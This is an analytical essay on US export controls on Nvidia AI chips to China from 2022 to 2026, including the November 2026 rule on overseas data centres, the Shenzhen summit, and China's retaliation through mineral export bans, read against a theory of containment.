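In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, from selling its best chips to China without a licence. It also restricted sales of the machines that China would need to make such chips itself. Nvidia responded with slower versions that fell just within the limits, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department lowered the limits to cover those. In December 2024 the department also restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

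The Biden administration's last extension, the "AI Diffusion Rule" of January 2025, would have sorted all countries into tiers with different access to chips. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend toward tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts".

President Trump tightened the limits in 2025 and then loosened them. In April his government blocked sales of the H20, a weak chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it agreed to let them resume. After meeting Xi that autumn, Trump said he would also allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging H200 applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops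 shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia had to bring them into the United States and pay a 25 percent tariff before sending them on to China.

By 11 May 2026 the department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of what the two chipmakers had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although the Pentagon has identified both as having ties to the Chinese military.

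In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By then China was responsible for much of the obstruction. Beijing had set up its own import licences, and it did not let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent until August. Each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

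On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but was no longer shipping any and had no plans to resume. It gave no reason for the halt, and American approval had not lapsed.

Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the quarter's sales had included all 600,000, each chip would have sold for about $4,000, far below what Nvidia charges. Either the figure is too high or most of those chips did not count as sales in that quarter.

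### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips can still rent time on them in data centres abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies.

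On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule to stop this. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Officials will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

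The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. By Nvidia's published specifications, an H200 has a little under 16,000 units, so a data centre could offer Chinese customers the equivalent of about 760 H200s without a licence. Linked sites count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster into smaller linked ones.

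The rule does not cover the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products or videos. It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to American chips.

Officials disagreed about the rule before it came out. The Commerce Department's press release, unusually, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly that Commerce was slow to act on Megaspeed.

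| November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 | Commerce files the rule on overseas data centres |
| 17 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China |
| 19 | The rule takes effect, and Trump meets Xi in Shenzhen |
| 20 | Bessent says older Nvidia chips need no further restrictions |
| 23 | Huang returns as Nvidia's chief executive after Trump intervenes |
| 24 | China extends its suspension of a ban on mineral exports to the United States |

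### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

The meeting was friendly but made no progress on the chip dispute. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reported that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. Bessent said the two presidents agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but he named no specific result on trade, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each country's goods was unfinished, and the two sides left it for another meeting in December.

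*Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026) gives the Chinese account of the talks, which mentions an action plan for "strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI and drug control. None of this limits what either country may build or sell. The agreement on military AI would matter if both governments kept it, but neither has explained how the other could check its compliance.

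Still, the meeting took place on the day the rule came into force. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the rule broke the two leaders' understandings and threatened unspecified countermeasures. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was being patient because different American agencies had "different practices". American disunity makes Washington's promises less reliable, but here it may have given Washington some time, since Beijing could blame the rule on Trump's officials and keep dealing with Trump.

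### The case for selling and the case against

Trump has said that one side of the American argument "wants to be friendly with China". People on that side say that chip sales keep relations calm and Chinese companies reliant on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell the Chinese enough for their developers to become addicted to American technology. Huang has argued for sales on commercial grounds, calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

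Developers write software for particular chips, and moving it to another company's chips is slow and expensive. When Chinese laboratories stay with Nvidia, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, also has fewer customers, and so less money and experience to improve its chips.

The argument against selling China the chips is that they strengthen a military and technological rival. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that advanced AI could help China develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and could support cyber-espionage and disinformation. Bessent argues that America's lead in AI is its best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using.

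American policy has followed both arguments at once, and the result looks inconsistent. If the government thinks Chinese companies might pass computing power to the military, it has little obvious reason to approve 150,000 H200s for Tencent. The best defence is that the H200 is an older chip. Chinese companies cannot legally buy Nvidia's newest chips, but the data centres they rent abroad can hold them, so closing that route while selling H200s at least keeps China a generation behind. Bessent seems to hold this view, since he pushed for the November rule and then said that sales of older chips needed no further limits.

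### Whether selling to preserve dependence is accommodation

The H200 policy obstructs China's growth by requiring a licence for every sale, imposing a 25 percent tariff and banning sales of better chips. It is containment compared with an open market, though milder than the earlier limits.

Selling H200s to China accommodates its AI companies, but the United States is also trying to keep China's chipmakers small by reducing the need for their chips. It continues to restrict the machines those chipmakers need, which it would have no reason to do if it were content to see China grow.

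China's leaders can see this too. An AI industry built on American chips is the kind of investment that Monteiro and Debs expect a stronger state to exploit, and Lutnick said openly that the aim was to make China dependent on them. Clinton made a similar mistake in 2000 when he argued for trade with China partly on the grounds that it would loosen the Communist Party's control.

An example shows when it makes sense for China to refuse American chips. Suppose China adds 100 units of computing power with each new generation of American chips it buys. If it buys Chinese chips instead, it adds 70 units in the first generation and 90 in the second, because its chipmakers improve as orders come in. If it buys American chips and Washington cuts it off before the second generation, it adds only 20 units in that generation, because its own chipmakers didn't get the orders they needed to improve.

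Over two generations, Chinese chips bring 160 units. American chips bring 200 if sales continue and 120 if they stop. Buying American chips is therefore better only if the chance that sales stop is below one half. The US government changed its rules on chips for China in 2022, 2023 and 2024, twice in 2025 and twice in 2026, so a Chinese planner might well put that chance above one half.

A single Chinese company's orders hardly affect how fast Huawei improves, so it would rather buy Nvidia's better chip now and leave others to support Chinese suppliers. Beijing has therefore had to restrict imports that its own companies want. It has allowed some imports, and several large internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each. This eases the worst shortages without letting Nvidia take over the market.

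The dependence argument therefore has a practical flaw, because it requires China to keep buying American chips. Bessent himself noted a "paucity of orders" from China and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips. Selling more freely in 2022 might have delayed that effort. By 2026 the United States had shown so often that it could stop the supply that an offer of somewhat older chips was unlikely to persuade China to rely on it again.

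### How much computing power China has lost

The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports an earlier forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres overseas and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. If enforcement closed both routes completely, China would have about 60 percent of the forecast amount, and its other sources would have to grow by two-thirds to make up the difference.

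The limits are unlikely to cut off all access. Data centres can apply for licences, those below the threshold don't need one, and smugglers adapt. The 7 percent estimate is the weaker of the two because nobody can measure smuggling directly. But the November rule clearly targets a much larger source of computing power than smuggling, and China's own policy increases the rule's effect. Beijing had pushed Chinese companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, and using those chips through foreign data centres may now require a further American licence.

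China's own chips are less advanced than America's. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying China is "probably many years behind" in building them, though he has reason to make American policy look successful. The Institute for Progress's forecast also suggests that China is short of good domestic chips, since Chinese companies would have little reason to rent or smuggle so many foreign ones if they could get enough at home. US limits on chipmaking machines probably explain part of the shortage, though Huawei would have trailed Nvidia for some years even without them.

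Chinese chips, however, are already useful for running AI models. The Chinese company DeepSeek has adapted some of its models to Huawei's Ascend chips. Training a leading model usually demands more of a chip than running one, but serving users takes a large and growing share of the world's AI chips. Every model that DeepSeek adapts to Huawei's chips also makes it easier to leave Nvidia, so anyone who hoped to keep China dependent on US chips has reason to worry.

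The gap in AI seems much narrower than the gap in chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that American senators, in a letter of 12 November, cited estimates that China's best systems were six to nine months behind. Supporters of the controls can argue that the gap would have closed without them, while critics can respond that four years of restrictions gained less than a year. We can't tell from the estimates who is right, because nobody knows how far ahead the United States would be if it had sold China chips without restriction. Chinese developers also used rented and smuggled chips during those years, so the estimates reflect progress under leaky controls rather than strict ones.

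A lead of six to nine months would matter much more if AI changed the military balance within a year or two than if the change took twenty years.

### What China did in return

China retaliated most clearly by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, just after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these minerals in products from chips to military equipment, and China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. In 2025 it also restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. The Straits Times credits these restrictions with helping to make Washington back down in that year's trade war.

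China suspended much of this after the two governments agreed a truce in South Korea in autumn 2025, but it has not given up the leverage. By September 2026, American officials were complaining that rare earth deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

| Chinese measure | Who it affects | Position at the end of November 2026 |
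|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony (December 2024) | American industry | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports with military uses to the US military (December 2024) | American armed forces and their suppliers | In force |
| Additional controls on rare earths (2025) | American industry | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Limits on imports of H200 chips (2026) | Nvidia and Chinese AI companies | In force |

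China's ban on supplying the American military comes closest to a military response. China announced it together with the ban on gallium but left it in place when it suspended the rest, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The ban may make some American weapons slower or more expensive to build, but it adds nothing to China's own forces.

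China has also spent heavily on making its own chips. A state investment fund set up in May 2024 has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as its two predecessors combined. Those earlier funds date from 2014 and 2019, before the AI chip controls. China already wanted its own chip industry when the United States was still selling it almost anything, though the controls can explain why the effort has become more urgent.

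China's military spending did not clearly speed up after 2022, although Monteiro expects a contained major power to arm. The chip controls are therefore good evidence that containment provokes retaliation and self-reliance, but so far very little evidence that it provokes a military build-up.

A defender of Monteiro could answer that chips are latent power. If China made its own advanced chips, it could put them in missiles and drones without anyone's permission, and could act more boldly as a result. This worry is reasonable, but it also applies to accommodation, since trade gave China latent power too.

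China's withholding of minerals suggests a gap in the theory. Monteiro expects a contained state to make containment more burdensome by arming, but China did so within a few months by withholding minerals, which was much quicker and cheaper than building a navy. Japan in 1941 had no comparable leverage over the United States. It was also running out of oil, whereas chips keep working after sales stop. A contained state with economic leverage may have less need to arm, at least until the dominant state finds other suppliers.

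China's restraint in November 2026 had other causes too. Xi has reason to want quiet relations before a major party congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if the next American move goes further. The new suspension lasts only two months, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

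China has some time before it must decide whether to bring back its gallium ban. The wider trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 and the suspension of the ban on 27 January. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, which takes them to 17 February. Unless Beijing extends the suspension again, it will therefore have to decide before it knows how strictly Washington intends to enforce the rule.
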